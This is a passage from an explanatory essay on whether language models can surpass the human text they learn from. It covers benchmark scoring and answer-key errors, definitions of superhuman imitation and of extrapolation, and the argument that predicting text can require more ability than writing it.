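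A test can also limit how far above the human level a model can score. The puzzle benchmark *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) divides the human baseline for a level by the number of actions the model takes to complete it, then squares the result. If the baseline is 10 actions and the model takes 100, its score is 1%. Scores are capped at 115%, so a model that takes half as many actions as the baseline gets the same score as one that takes a tenth.

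Consistency matters when nobody can tell which of several attempts is right. In *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?*, Ansari, Sun and colleagues (2026) gave OpenAI's GPT-5.6-Sol four attempts at each of the 116 advanced physics questions left in a benchmark after experts removed those they found faulty. The model got 78.7% of its attempts right, but it got at least one attempt right on 91.4% of the questions.

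A model can most easily outdo individual people by covering more subjects than any one of them can. *TheoPhysEval* (Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) contains 50 unpublished calculations from specialists in theoretical physics, on subjects from fluid flow to quantum gravity. Most require adapting a known technique to a new case. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, which could search the web and write programs, got 49 of the 50 final answers right, at an average cost of under $3 per problem. Chandra and colleagues doubt that any physicist could attempt more than a fraction of the problems.

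On total score, then, the model was far ahead of the best individual. Depth is harder to judge, because no physicists took the test under controlled conditions. Chandra and colleagues estimate that a world expert would need about a day or less for a typical problem, and experts in neighbouring fields considerably longer. Each problem came with a solution from its contributor, sometimes worked out with AI's help. The contributors' pooled score was therefore 50 out of 50 by construction, and no model could have beaten it.

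### Errors in the answer key

This limit applies whenever people write the answer key. Near the top of such a test, a better machine can get a lower score. If the key is wrong on 5% of the questions, a machine that is always right scores 95%, while one that gives the key's answer every time, including the wrong ones, scores 100%.

This problem arose in TheoPhysEval. Chandra and colleagues at first marked several more of Astra's answers wrong. When they went back to the experts, they found subtle errors in the original solutions, and in each case the corrected solution agreed with Astra's. On those problems, Astra meets the fifth standard if it is compared only with the first answer of the specialist who set the question. But the specialists could correct their solutions once they looked again, so this does not show that the problems were beyond human physicists.

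Ansari and colleagues found such errors on a larger scale when they asked physicists to review answers on six physics benchmarks. Of 308 apparent model errors, the physicists attributed 194 to faulty questions or reference answers, 95 to graders that had rejected a correct answer, and only 19 to the model. In one case, a grading program gave no credit for P/(3√6) because the answer key had the equivalent √6P/18. In another, the question did not specify which of two standard conventions to use, and the choice changed the answer by a factor of four.

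On the physics questions of Humanity's Last Exam, a benchmark written by experts, GPT-5.6-Sol's score rose from 47.3% to 78.7% after Ansari and colleagues removed the 86 questions, out of 202, that the audit found faulty. They argue that this did not simply remove the model's failures, since in many cases its solution had been correct and the reference answer wrong.

Both teams found these errors by looking at answers that disagreed with the key. On four of the six benchmarks, Ansari and colleagues reviewed only questions on which every attempt by GPT-5.6-Sol had been marked wrong. Such a review misses any question on which the model and the key share a mistake, so it can more easily show that a score was too low than that it was too high.

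Some tests avoid the problem because the correct answer doesn't depend on a person's opinion. A chess program wins or loses, and TasteVal scores each result on data the researcher has not seen. Cunningham suggests a similar approach for image recognition, where answers are usually checked against human labels and people may overlook a dog in a photograph. A tester could take new photographs of dogs, or blur existing ones until people could not recognise the dogs. The tester would still know what each picture showed, so a model could score higher than any human viewer.

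### Tasks where people define the right answer

Better answer keys do not help where human judgement determines which answer is right. As Cunningham points out, an ordinary sentence means what people take it to mean. Content moderation is similar when a post counts as unacceptable if most of a panel of raters say it is. Under that rule, a model that disagreed with the whole panel would be wrong by definition.

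A model can still outperform individuals on such tasks. *AI Models Exceed Individual Human Accuracy in Predicting Everyday Social Norms* (2025) tested how well models could predict the average American opinion of everyday behaviour in various situations. GPT-4.5's predictions accounted for 89% of the variation in these averages and GPT-5's for 91%, and several models were more accurate than the vast majority of individual people. But no model could beat the averaged human answer, because that average is the correct answer on this task. A model that perfectly predicted the average person's answers would get the highest possible score here but a poor one in physics.

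When people judge a piece of writing rather than supply the answer, their taste can define success without limiting it to what people can write. Readers may prefer a summary that none of them could have written. Cunningham cites an experiment in which people preferred summaries from a model trained on human ratings to human-written ones 70% of the time. He doubts that the comparison was entirely fair, because it was unclear whether the human writers had been aiming for the qualities that the raters rewarded.

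### Being better on every measure

All the standards so far reduce performance to a single score, but many tasks are judged on several measures, which people weigh differently. One driver may care more about arriving early and another about a smooth ride. *Towards Uniformly Superhuman Autonomy via Subdominance Minimization* (Ziebart, Choudhury and colleagues, 2022) proposes a definition for *imitation learning*, in which a machine learns a task from human demonstrations. Under this definition, the machine's behaviour is superhuman relative to a demonstration if it is at least as good on every measure. Economists call this Pareto dominance.

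This definition is useful because nobody has to know how the demonstrator weighed the costs. If the machine is no slower and no jerkier, its total cost is no higher under any nonnegative weights, even if every demonstrator had different priorities. Ziebart and colleagues call a machine *γ-superhuman* if it dominates at least a share γ of human demonstrations, and regard 100% as the ideal.

That ideal is often impossible. Suppose three people move a cursor to a target, and their scores for time and jerkiness, where lower is better, are (2, 6), (4, 3) and (6, 7). A machine that scores (3, 4) is better than the human average on both measures, but it dominates only the third person, because it is slower than the first and jerkier than the second. A machine can dominate all three only if some way of moving the cursor is as fast as the first person and as smooth as the second.

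Ziebart and colleagues therefore train the machine to minimize its *subdominance*, which measures how far it falls short of dominating each demonstration. For the machine's behaviour ξ, a demonstration ξ̃ and cost measures f₁ to f_K, one version is:

$$\text{subdom}(\xi, \tilde{\xi}) = \sum_{k=1}^{K} \max\left(0,\; \alpha_k\left(f_k(\xi) - f_k(\tilde{\xi})\right) + \beta_k\right)$$

αₖ sets how much a shortfall on measure k counts, and βₖ is the margin by which the machine should win. With every α and β equal to 1, the machine in the example has a subdominance of 2 against each of the first two people and 0 against the third. The third person's poor demonstration therefore has no influence on the training, whereas training to match average human costs would move the machine's performance towards it.

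The researchers tested this on recordings of 300 cursor movements by each of 20 people. Their method dominated 78% of the demonstrations kept back for testing. An established method, which learns a cost function that makes the human demonstrations probable, dominated 50%, or 72% at best after they removed slow demonstrations from its training data. *Imitation Learning via Focused Satisficing* (2025) later reinterpreted subdominance. It assumes that demonstrators aim for acceptable behaviour rather than the best possible, and uses subdominance to measure how far a machine's behaviour is from what they would be certain to accept.

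Next-token prediction is closer to what Ziebart and colleagues call behavioural cloning, which predicts the action a person would take in each situation. They write that cloning generally limits a learner, at best, to the most common action among its demonstrators. Their own method avoids this limit partly because the researchers give it a list of measures on which lower is better, and the pretraining loss contains no such list. For cursor movements, six measures based on position, speed and acceleration were enough. Essays and proofs have no comparable list that everyone accepts, and each measure added to one would make it harder for a model to outperform even one person on every measure.

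## What counts as extrapolation

A model can outperform its sources without writing anything new. In the Australian example, greedy decoding always produces "Canberra", the answer that half of the writers gave. Going beyond the training text is different, and researchers usually call it *extrapolation*. They use the word in several senses, so an output can be extrapolation in one sense but not in another.

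### Outside the convex hull

A common definition of extrapolation is geometric. Each training example is a point, with one coordinate for each number that describes it. The *convex hull* of these points is the set of all their weighted averages. For three points on a sheet of paper, it is the filled triangle with those points as its corners. A prediction for a new point is interpolation if the point lies inside the hull and extrapolation if it lies outside.

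Balestriero, Pesenti and LeCun (2021), in *Learning in High Dimension Always Amounts to Extrapolation*, showed that almost every new point falls outside the hull when the data have many dimensions. They start from a theorem about points scattered evenly through a ball in d dimensions. As d grows, a new point almost certainly falls outside the hull of N earlier points if N is below 2^(d/2)/d, and almost certainly inside if N is above it. At d = 100, the threshold is about 11 trillion points, and even a 32-by-32-pixel colour image has 3,072 dimensions.

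The reason is that a point lies outside the hull whenever some weighted sum of its coordinates is higher than the same sum for every training point. Each extra dimension adds more such sums. With enough of them, a new point will exceed every training point on at least one, even if it is ordinary on the rest.

Real images behave the same way. Balestriero and colleagues ran ImageNet photographs through a trained image-recognition network, which describes each photograph with 512 numbers. When they kept 10 of those numbers, chosen at random, 90% of the test photographs lay inside the hull of the training photographs. The share fell to 26% with 20 numbers and 1% with 30.

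The definition is even less informative for text. A program can encode a text of fixed length as a row of zeros and ones, with a single 1 for each position marking the token there. Every such row is a corner of a high-dimensional cube, and no corner of a cube is a weighted average of other corners. So any text that differs from every training text by even one token, such as a copy with a typing error, is outside their hull and counts as extrapolation.

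The definition is exact, and applying it does not require looking inside a model. But it does not separate hard cases from easy ones. Balestriero and colleagues note that image classifiers do very well on points outside the hull, and conclude that being outside it is a poor guide to how well a model will perform.

Ord (2024), in *Interpolation, Extrapolation, Hyperpolation*, divides the region outside the hull into two parts. If all the data lie on one line drawn across a sheet of paper, Ord uses "extrapolation" only for guesses about points further along that line. A guess about a point off the line is *hyperpolation*, because it involves a direction in which the data never varied.

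Ord gives an example where such a guess is reasonable. Scientists find that their measurements follow the curve cos(√(x² + 400)), in which the 400 looks arbitrary. The 400 would make sense if the curve were a slice, at y = 20, through a circular pattern of ripples, cos(√(x² + y²)). Anyone who prefers simple explanations can then predict the height of the surface everywhere on the sheet. Infinitely many other surfaces contain the same curve, so the prediction depends on that preference as well as on the data.

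As of 2024, generative models had apparently found nothing new in mathematics or science, and Ord suspected this was because they were weak at hyperpolation. AI systems have since solved open problems, so there is no longer a lack of discoveries to explain.

### Outside the support

At temperature 1, a language model gives every finite text some chance of appearing. Softmax turns every token's score into a positive number before rescaling, so no token has a probability of exactly zero, and a text's probability is the product of its tokens' probabilities. Every finite text is therefore in the model's *support*, the set of outcomes whose probability is above zero. If extrapolation meant producing something outside that support, no output would count.

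If the support is instead the set of sequences that occur in the training collection, nearly every long text is outside it, because long passages rarely occur twice.

A more useful question is how many samples a user would have to draw to get a given output. An output with probability p appears on average once in 1/p samples. A text of 1,000 tokens, each with a probability of 0.9, has a probability of 0.9¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 10⁻⁴⁶. No one will ever get that exact text by random sampling, but greedy decoding would produce it on the first attempt because every token in it is the most likely one. The number of samples needed therefore depends on the sampling method as well as the model.

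The example also shows why p should be the probability of a result, not of an exact wording. A mathematician can write the same proof in many ways. If there were 10⁴⁴ acceptable versions with a probability of 10⁻⁴⁶ each, one sample in a hundred would contain a correct proof. This single-attempt probability determines pass@k.

Sampling cannot measure very small values of p. If 1,000 samples contain no correct proof, p could still be as high as about 0.3%, or it could be 10⁻⁴⁶. Even a well-measured p shows only how hard an output is to get, not how far it lies from the training text. A model that can add will, on its first try, give a sum that nobody has written down, but it might need millions of tries to recite an obscure paragraph from its own training data.

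### Interpolation in a learned representation

The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus has argued since the 1990s that neural networks interpolate well and extrapolate badly. He explains the experiment behind this view in *Not on the Best Path*, an interview with Hoffmann. He trained small networks to copy binary numbers from input to output, using only even numbers. The networks could copy some even numbers that weren't in the training data, but they failed systematically on odd ones. In binary, every even number ends in 0, so the last digit never changed during training.

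Mitchell, Minervini and colleagues (2018), in *Extrapolation in NLP*, report the computer scientist Thomas Dietterich's view that no method extrapolates. He considers apparent extrapolation from one kind of case to another to be interpolation in a representation that makes the two look alike.

Mitchell and colleagues repeated the copying task with five-digit binary numbers, training on the even numbers from 0 to 30 and testing on the odd ones. A plain linear network had a mean squared error of 0.99 on the odd numbers, while four altered versions all had errors below 0.0001. One of them applied the same rule at every digit position, so what it learned about the other digits also applied to the last. Another first converted the five digits into the single number they represent. After that conversion, every test number except 31 lies between two training numbers, as 7 lies between 6 and 8, and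 the network only has to fill a gap. The conversion moved these test cases from outside the training data to inside it without changing which numbers the network was trained on.

The researchers chose these representations by hand, whereas large networks learn their own. The usual account of what they learn uses the idea of a *manifold*, a surface, possibly curved, with fewer dimensions than the space around it. Ord gives the example of the world's mobile phones. Each phone's position takes three coordinates, but together the phones lie on the two-dimensional surface of the Earth. According to Manning's *Fundamentals of machine learning*, a textbook chapter, deep networks generalise because real data concentrate on such surfaces, where a smooth mapping can interpolate between examples.

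*Interpolation, extrapolation, and local generalization in common neural networks* (Bonnasse-Gahot, 2022) studies small image classifiers whose last hidden layer describes each image with 128 numbers. A second network could compress these to 8 or even 4 numbers and restore them well enough to keep the classifier as accurate as before. In the compressed space, the vast majority of test images fell inside the convex hull of the training images.

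Balestriero and colleagues had warned about compression of this kind. They used eight popular methods to flatten the corners of a high-dimensional cube into two dimensions. The resulting pictures placed many corners among the others, although no corner is in the hull of the rest. Bonnasse-Gahot's compression at least kept everything the classifier needed, which those methods did not have to do. Freeborn (2026), in *A Model of Understanding in Deep Learning Systems*, thinks that most predictions are probably both outside the hull of the raw data and close to interpolation on the manifold, which would make both sides right.

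A language model's learned representation can differ a great deal from the text itself. Maltoni and Ferrara (2023), in *Arithmetic with Language Models*, trained a very small transformer to add two numbers between 0 and 127, written in binary. They trained it on 12,288 of the 16,384 possible pairs, and it got all of the others right. In further runs, they held back 4,096 pairs that were similar either in their digits or in their size. Accuracy on the held-back pairs was still 100% when they had similar digits, but fell to 93.7% when both numbers lay between 32 and 95. Since accuracy fell only when the missing pairs were close in size, the model seems to turn the digits into something like quantities before adding them.

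Dietterich is right that distance on the page can mislead, but his reply can explain away any success. Mitchell and colleagues give the example of Edmond Halley, who in 1705 used Newton's law of gravity to predict the return of a comet. Its orbital period was about 75 years, twice as long as any that Newton had known. Dietterich could call this interpolation because Newton's law makes comets and planets look alike, but finding that representation was the achievement, whatever the prediction is called. If critics can choose the representation after seeing the result, they can call every success interpolation and every failure extrapolation, and the claim that models only interpolate no longer predicts anything.

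### Distance from the data

In the interview with Hoffmann, Marcus says these systems work well on things close to the training set and break down far enough away from it. This claim about distance is easier to test than one about a sharp boundary, and some evidence supports it. Bonnasse-Gahot found that closeness to training examples predicted a classifier's accuracy better than whether an image lay inside the hull. The addition experiment is also consistent with it, since the model did worse on the 32-to-95 block even though that block sat in the middle of the range, with training pairs all around it.

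Cen, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Perturbation is All You Need for Extrapolating Language Models*, give a precise account of what can go wrong at a distance. Models that agree on all the training data can disagree beyond it, and the data offer no way to choose between them. The *extrapolation uncertainty* of a class of models 𝒫 measures the worst such disagreement:

$$U_{\mathcal{P}}(\delta) = \sup_{x' :\, d(x', \mathcal{X}) \le \delta} \;\; \sup_{\substack{P, Q \in \mathcal{P} \\ P = Q \text{ on } \mathcal{X}}} \mathrm{TV}\big(P(\cdot \mid x'),\, Q(\cdot \mid x')\big)$$

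Here 𝒳 is the set of contexts seen in training, and d(x′, 𝒳) is the distance from a new context x′ to the nearest of them. TV, the total variation distance, is the largest difference between the probabilities that two models give to the same set of next tokens, and it ranges from 0 to 1. U(δ) is the most that two models in the class can disagree, as measured by TV, on any context within distance δ of 𝒳 if they make identical predictions on all the training contexts. Strictly, it is the smallest number that no such disagreement exceeds. U(0) is always 0, and U(δ) never decreases as δ grows.

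Two functions are enough to see how this works. Let f copy a binary number exactly, and let g copy it but always write 0 as the last digit:

| Input | f | g |
|---|---|---|
| 0110 (6) | 0110 | 0110 |
| 1000 (8) | 1000 | 1000 |
| 0111 (7) | 0111 | 0110 |

On even numbers, f and g always agree, so no set of even numbers can determine which is right. On odd numbers they always disagree, and if each model gives its answer probability 1, their total variation distance is 1. Every odd number is one digit away from an even one, so a class that contains both models has an extrapolation uncertainty of 1 at a distance of one digit. Marcus's networks ended up close to g. The version from Mitchell and colleagues that treats every digit alike cannot represent g, so it had to learn f.

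The definition correctly attributes extrapolation to the combination of data and model class. *Distributional Extrapolation for Interactions* (2026) likewise summarises earlier research as showing that how a model behaves beyond its data depends strongly on its structure.

For large language models, though, the worst case over the whole class is not very informative. A big enough network could reproduce its training text and do nearly anything elsewhere, so the uncertainty is probably close to its maximum even one token away from the data. Training selects one model from that class, and whether that model resembles f or g is an empirical question.

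A model's output can also be wrong when its uncertainty is low. Cen and colleagues reduce uncertainty by randomly altering each prompt before it reaches the model, for instance by inserting synonyms. This can turn an unfamiliar prompt into a familiar one, which is close to what Dietterich described. In tests on models with up to 1.3 billion parameters, the alterations made the generated text more like human text in nearly every comparison. But a program that replaced every prompt with the same sentence would reduce the uncertainty to zero, and the model's output would no longer depend on what the user wrote.

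What counts as extrapolation also depends on how distance is measured. One option Cen and colleagues suggest is to count the positions at which two texts differ. By that count, a command is very close to the same command with "not" added at the end, while a faithful paraphrase may be as far from the original as a text on another subject.

### New combinations of known parts

Much of what people call going beyond the data is *compositional novelty*, where every part of the output occurs in the training data but the combination is new. For example, a model that has seen red squares, blue squares and red circles might have to describe a blue circle.

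Testing factors separately doesn't always show what they do together. Suppose doctors have tested one drug at various doses x and another at various doses y, but never both together, and each unit of either drug lowers blood pressure by one point. The formulas x + y and x + y + xy both fit all the results, because xy is zero whenever one of the doses is zero. For one unit of each drug, the first predicts a drop of 2 points and the second 3. *Distributional Extrapolation for Interactions* addresses training data of this shape, which lie along the axes and leave the space between them empty. Any prediction for that space depends on an assumption about how the factors interact.

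Mitchell and colleagues tested such an assumption on a language task. Their original model judged whether one sentence contradicts another. It recognised 85.9% of the contradictions in a test set, but only 78.1% when they swapped the two sentences in each pair, although contradiction works both ways. A version they built to treat both orders alike scored 85.7% and 85.2%. These models were small by today's standards, so the scores are weak evidence about current systems, but they show that a model can handle two parts in one order and fail when the same parts appear in a new order.

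With this definition, it is hard to decide what counts as a part. If the parts are tokens, every new text is a combination of known parts, but if they are whole sentences, most new texts contain new parts. A researcher who specifies the parts and the rule for combining them in advance can hold back some combinations from training and get a clear result by testing the model on them. If the parts and the rule aren't specified, "it only recombines its training data" is true of any text in a known language.

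Ord's discussion of evolution helps show that known parts can be combined into something new. Three billion years ago, all life was single-celled. Its DNA used the same four letters as today, and mutations rearranged them into genomes for eyes and wings, very different from any that existed then. Mutation alone does not reliably find good genomes, however; the environment selects them. A language model's vocabulary can likewise spell out an undiscovered theory. The important question is whether the model gives that theory a high enough probability for anyone to find it.

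### New wording and new ideas

An *n-gram* is a run of n consecutive words or tokens. *N-gram novelty* is the share of a text's n-grams that do not occur in some reference collection, such as the training text. It takes little computation and is good at exposing copying. The result depends heavily on n, rising from near zero for pairs of words to near 100% for runs of twenty.

Its main fault is that it measures how new the wording is rather than the ideas. A translation of *Hamlet* into a language that didn't yet have one would score as almost entirely new, while a startling idea in plain words might score low.

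*GENIE* (2026) proposes a measure of how novel a story's content is. For a given writing prompt, a language model writes questions about six features of a story: its characters, perspective, plot, setting, social atmosphere and style. Another model answers the questions for the story under test and for each story in a comparison set. The story's novelty on a feature is the average dissimilarity between its answers and those for the comparison stories. Because the measure scores each feature separately, it can show that a story has a novel setting but a stock plot, which a single score would hide.

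To test the measure, the researchers took 100 model-written stories and had a language model change one feature at a time. They also had each story paraphrased, which should leave its content as it was. They expressed the effect on each score in standard deviations and compared it with several older measures, including the Creativity Index, which is based on n-grams:

| Change to the story | *GENIE* | Creativity Index |
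|---|---|---|
| New setting | 0.93 | 0.97 |
| New plot | 0.71 | 0.93 |
| Paraphrase only | 0.03 | 1.29 |

The Creativity Index rose more for a paraphrase than for a new plot. *GENIE* hardly reacted to the paraphrases.

The comparison set consisted of 3,404 stories by 21 language models, so a high score means that a story is unlike what models usually write. A plot copied from an obscure novel in the training text could score very well. The measure is also designed to ignore quality, so incoherent stories can look highly novel, and the researchers had to filter them out first.

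### Better than anything in the data

The ceiling claim is about quality, which need not accompany novelty. A page of random characters is very different from every human text, but it is worthless. An answer can also be better than the data without being about anything new. Ord describes a case he calls *autopolation*, in which someone estimates a value at a point that is already in the data. If the measurements are noisy, a curve fitted to all of them can be closer to the true value at that point than the measurement taken there.

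"Better than the data" can mean that one output is better than every example in the training text, or that a model's outputs are better on average than those of the best single source. "Transcendence" refers only to the second. The first is a hard standard to meet for a model trained on most of the world's surviving literature and science, because a new poem would have to be better than every poem in the collection.

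Either version requires a task where the best human answers can still be improved on. A correct sum can't be, so in arithmetic a model can at most make fewer mistakes than people do. Chess and physics leave more room for improvement, because one move can win more often than another and one theory can predict more accurately than another.

### Five cases

The definitions come apart when applied to particular outputs. Consider these five:

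- The sum of two 15-digit numbers that nobody has ever written down together. There are about 8 × 10²⁹ such pairs, so this describes almost all of them.
- A sonnet about a television episode broadcast after training, with a summary of the plot in the prompt.
- A translation between two languages that no one person speaks, when the training text contains translations of each into other languages.
- A good move in a chess position that has never occurred before.
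- The special theory of relativity, from a model trained only on text up to 1900. That text would include Maxwell's equations and the failure of Michelson and Morley to detect the Earth's motion through the ether, but nothing by Einstein.

The table shows whether each one is extrapolation under each definition. The hull and support definitions are applied to the prompt and answer together.

| Definition | Sum | Sonnet | Translation | Chess move | Relativity |
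|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outside the convex hull | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Outside the model's support | No | No | No | No | No |
| Beyond the examples in a learned representation | No, if it encodes quantity | Probably not | No, if the languages share it | No, if it encodes what matters in the position | Unknown |
| Far from the data | In digits, not in size | Only in the plot details | Only from direct translations, as there are none | Usually not, but one moved pawn can change the best move | Less in wording than in ideas |
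| New combination of known parts | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | In part |
| New wording or new idea | Wording | Wording, perhaps ideas | Wording | Perhaps an idea | Both |
| Better than anything in the data | No | Only if it beats the best sonnets | Only as a direct translation | Only if it beats the best players' moves | Yes |

Some of these entries are judgements. The one for sums relies on Maltoni and Ferrara's result, which covered numbers only up to 127. Relativity is "in part" a new combination because much of the mathematics was in print by 1900, but Einstein also gave up the assumption that two events are simultaneous either for everyone or for no one. We can use the definition to decide whether that rearranges known ideas or adds a new one only if someone has listed the parts beforehand.

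The convex hull and the support cannot settle the dispute, because each classifies a routine sum and relativity the same way. N-gram novelty is only slightly better. Replacing the support with the expected number of samples does distinguish the two cases. A model that has learned to add needs about one attempt to produce the sum, but it might need more attempts than anyone could ever make to produce relativity. Learned representations and distance help predict where a model will fail, provided that the researcher fixes the representation or the distance before seeing the results.

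That leaves two definitions of going beyond the training text. Compositional novelty works when the parts are named in advance. Novelty of ideas covers the more ambitious cases, and the easiest of these to check is discovery, meaning a true statement absent from the training data. The ceiling claim depends only on quality, so showing that a model's outputs lie outside the hull of its training data doesn't refute it, and showing that the model interpolates on a manifold doesn't support it.

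## Why predicting human text can demand more than writing it

In *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators*, the AI safety researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky (2023) distinguished predicting human text from imitating it. An *imitator* has to write something that a person might have written, while a *predictor* has to give a high probability to what a particular person actually wrote, which is what the pretraining loss measures. Much of the ceiling claim's appeal comes from the intuition that a machine trained to copy people never needs an ability that people lack, and Yudkowsky argued that this intuition confuses the two tasks.

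Writers often choose the next token freely, take it from something they observed in the world, or arrive at it after days of work. A model that has only the preceding text must predict the token from that, which can take more ability than writing it did. A model that has reached the writers' level can therefore still lower its loss by improving further.

### A product and its factors

Yudkowsky imagines a web page that lists products of two prime numbers, each followed by the two primes. One line might be "4087, 61, 67". Whoever made the list picked 61 and 67 and multiplied them. A model processes the line from left to right, so it has to factor 4087 to predict the rest.

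Suppose every prime on the list has two digits, the smaller factor of each pair comes first, and each number is a single token. A model that has learned only to expect a two-digit prime, and gives all 21 the same probability, has a loss of 3.04 on the first factor, while a model that can factor has a loss of 0. Training therefore favours factoring, even if the person who made the list could only multiply.

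Predicting the numbers is hard because the page gives the product before the primes. If the primes came first, the model would only have to multiply. Tom Shlomi, commenting on Yudkowsky's post, observed that texts often describe an outcome before the events that led to it. For example, a chess record may name the winner before it lists the moves, so a model has to predict moves consistent with that player winning.

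Yudkowsky's second example uses a hash function, which turns a text of any length into a short string of characters called a hash. Computing the hash is easy, but recovering the text usually means guessing texts until one produces the same hash. A simple program can fill a page with hashes, each followed by its original text, but a model would have to reverse the hash function to predict those texts.

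He contrasts this with a system that only has to produce realistic pairs, which can pick a text first and then compute its hash. But Paul Christiano, another AI safety researcher, replied that completing a given beginning convincingly is even harder than predicting. If the hash comes first, an imitator, like a predictor, has to find the matching text. The task is hard because someone else chose the beginning, whether the system has to predict the rest or imitate it.

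### Text that records events

Few web pages list prime factors, but many report things their authors did not foresee. Scientists write the results section of a paper after running the experiment, whereas a model has to predict the results from the methods section and what it has learned from other papers. Similarly, a model has to predict the events in a news story, which the reporter only had to find out about.

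*The Limits of Next-Token Predictors Have Been Greatly Exaggerated* (2026) gives an example, credited to Yudkowsky and Soares, in which doctors record the case histories of patients with a new disease they do not understand. A bat farmer arrives with a cough and later develops a fever. The doctors only have to record the fever, but a model that has to predict it will do better the more it has learned about how the disease develops. It can learn this from many such records even if no doctor has described the pattern.

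A model also can't take the time that went into producing a text, such as months for a published proof or, in Yudkowsky's example, an hour for a rap battle. It computes each token in a fixed number of steps, set mainly by its number of layers. Writing out intermediate steps would give it more time, but the pretraining loss measures how well it predicts the finished text, which usually omits the drafts.

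### Text that nobody can predict

In the list of factors, the product completely determines the two primes, so the only difficulty in predicting them is computing them. The methods section of a paper partly determines the results. But this week's lottery numbers don't depend on last week's, so no amount of ability helps to predict them. This uncertainty is part of the entropy term of the loss, which is the same for every model.

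One of Yudkowsky's own examples is close to the lottery. He imagines a person making up nonsense words, and a mind that has read everything this person ever posted online and so gives the next word, "mongo", a 20% probability. Jan Kulveit, an AI safety researcher, argued in a comment on the post that this would take so much data and computation that it belongs in philosophical thought experiments. He thought a predictor with limited resources would not spend much of them on such strings.

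The loss therefore rewards superhuman ability only where the earlier text contains clues that people miss or cannot use. Plenty of text contains such clues, but how far a model could surpass people depends on the subject.

### From the reward to the trained model

Kulveit agreed that the prediction task does not stop at human intelligence, but objected to Yudkowsky's claim that it is "naked mathematical truth" that the task is harder than being a human. He argued that human brains also predict what their senses will tell them, and that doing this perfectly would be just as hard. In his view, what matters is how a system uses its limited resources. For example, the reward for guessing the winning lottery numbers is large, but we can infer very little from this about what people can do.

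Yudkowsky replied to Kulveit that he had only meant that being a human is not enough to solve the prediction task. He had written the post to answer people who think that training on human text cannot make a model smarter than the text.

Christiano illustrated the gap between a task's difficulty and a system's ability with a version of rock-paper-scissors in which the player sees the opponent's move in advance, but encrypted. Perfect play requires breaking the encryption, which may be harder than proving a famous theorem. Yet a program that ignores the encrypted move and plays at random still wins a third of its games. We therefore can't infer how clever a program is from the difficulty of the game it plays.

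The dispute continued in later reviews of *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators* on the forum LessWrong. One reviewer complained that the post defends only the claim that the training task is prediction, then draws a stronger conclusion about what the trained models are. Another accepted the conclusion but thought a step in the argument was invalid. A defender replied that the post is about whether the loss still rewards improvement once a model is about as capable as a human.

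On this reading, the argument succeeds, because the list of factors alone is enough to show that training can reward more ability than the author had. But it doesn't follow that training will produce that ability. In Bachmann and Nagarajan's path-finding task, choosing the right first step would have lowered the loss, but the models never learned to do it.

### Foreseeing a mistake and making it

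Yudkowsky also argued that models learn to predict human errors, which is different from being prone to them. He compared the model to an actress who knows a person well enough to guess their mistakes and can act them out without being as error-prone herself.

A pupil who always forgets to carry when adding will write that 47 + 38 is 75. After several pages of this pupil's homework, a language model that predicts well will give "75" a high probability and the correct answer, "85", a low one, so it will usually write 75 when sampled. In this case, better prediction makes the model's arithmetic no better than the pupil's.

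Kulveit pointed out that the easiest way to predict a systematic error is often to repeat the process that causes it. A model could predict 75 by adding without carrying, so unlike the actress, it would not have to know that the right answer is 85. Random slips are different because nobody can tell when one will occur. If a second pupil adds correctly but slips in one sum out of ten, the best prediction for each sum gives the right answer a probability of about 90%.

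A model trained to predict the homework of many pupils would need to add both with and without carrying, and to recognise which pupil's work it was predicting. It could then add correctly, but only in a suitable context, so its accuracy would depend partly on the prompt.

Christiano raised the related question of whether a model does its most useful thinking in order to predict what people will write, or by predicting what they will write. The loss function alone does not settle this. He suggested comparing two prompts, one that asks the model directly how a news story will turn out and another that has it continue a text in which a person reasons about the outcome step by step. If the second gives better answers, part of the model's ability comes from copying steps of human reasoning, which work for the model for the same reason they work for people.

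Christiano expected each prompt to do better in some respects. The answer matters for the ceiling claim because the first kind of ability isn't obviously tied to the human level, while the second depends on reasoning that people have written down. Even then, a model could apply that reasoning to more facts than any person knows.

### Guessing the next token against people

Researchers can more easily test whether models predict text better than people. For *Language Models Are Better Than Humans at Next-token Prediction* (2022, revised 2024), Shlegeris, Roger and colleagues built a game in which players guessed each token of a web passage in turn, seeing the right answer after each guess. Sixty people made 18,530 guesses and got 29% of them right. On the same collection of text, OpenAI's GPT-3 got 56%. GPT-Neo-125M, a model with only 125 million parameters, did better than every player.

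Part of this gap may arise because models work with fragments of words, which the players had not studied, although the website stopped players from entering anything that was not a token. When Shlegeris and colleagues counted only tokens that were whole words, which made up 62% of the text, the gap narrowed considerably. They could not tell how much of the narrowing came from removing the fragments. The filter also removed many rare names, and models may know better than people how common these are.

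Another objection is that people do not practise this task. Readers never have to name the most likely next token, and they may anticipate words without being able to report or rank their guesses. Seven players made more than 500 guesses each, which took roughly five hours, and still scored between 26% and 32%. This suggests that a few hours of practice make little difference, but the models were trained on billions of tokens. The game measures how well people guess on request, and their brains may predict better than that while reading.

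Accuracy also counts only the top guess, whereas the loss depends on the probability of the right token. Nobody can write down probabilities for 50,000 tokens, so in a second game the researchers showed 54 people two tokens at a time and asked how likely each was to be the real one. If h(y | c) is the probability that a person gives to the right token y in context c, it follows from such comparisons:

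$$h(y \mid c) = \left(\sum_{x} \frac{h(x \mid c)}{h(y \mid c)}\right)^{-1}$$

The sum covers every token x in the vocabulary, including y itself. For example, if someone thinks "Sydney" is half as likely as "Canberra", "Melbourne" a fifth as likely, and everything else negligible, the ratios add up to 1.7, so the person's probability for "Canberra" is 1/1.7, or about 0.59. Shlegeris and colleagues estimated the sum from a small sample of tokens drawn from GPT-2 Small.

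People did worse than GPT-2 Small (117 million parameters) by this measure too, but the evidence is weaker than that from the first game. The calculation assumes that all players would give the same probabilities, and some players found the scoring hard to understand. One overconfident answer can also greatly raise the estimated loss, so the result partly reflects how badly people put numbers on their beliefs.

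GPT-2 was nevertheless much worse than people at writing coherent text. Shlegeris and colleagues explain that a writer needs only one reasonable continuation, while a predictor has to weigh all the plausible ones. Ward A, another commenter on Yudkowsky's post, added that the loss counts every token equally. In a sentence about a rainy day in Nairobi, the capital of Kenya, a reader cares whether the model gets the country right, but "rainy" and "capital" count just as much in training. A model can therefore predict better than people on average but worse on the few tokens that determine whether an answer is right.

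### Predicting the results of experiments

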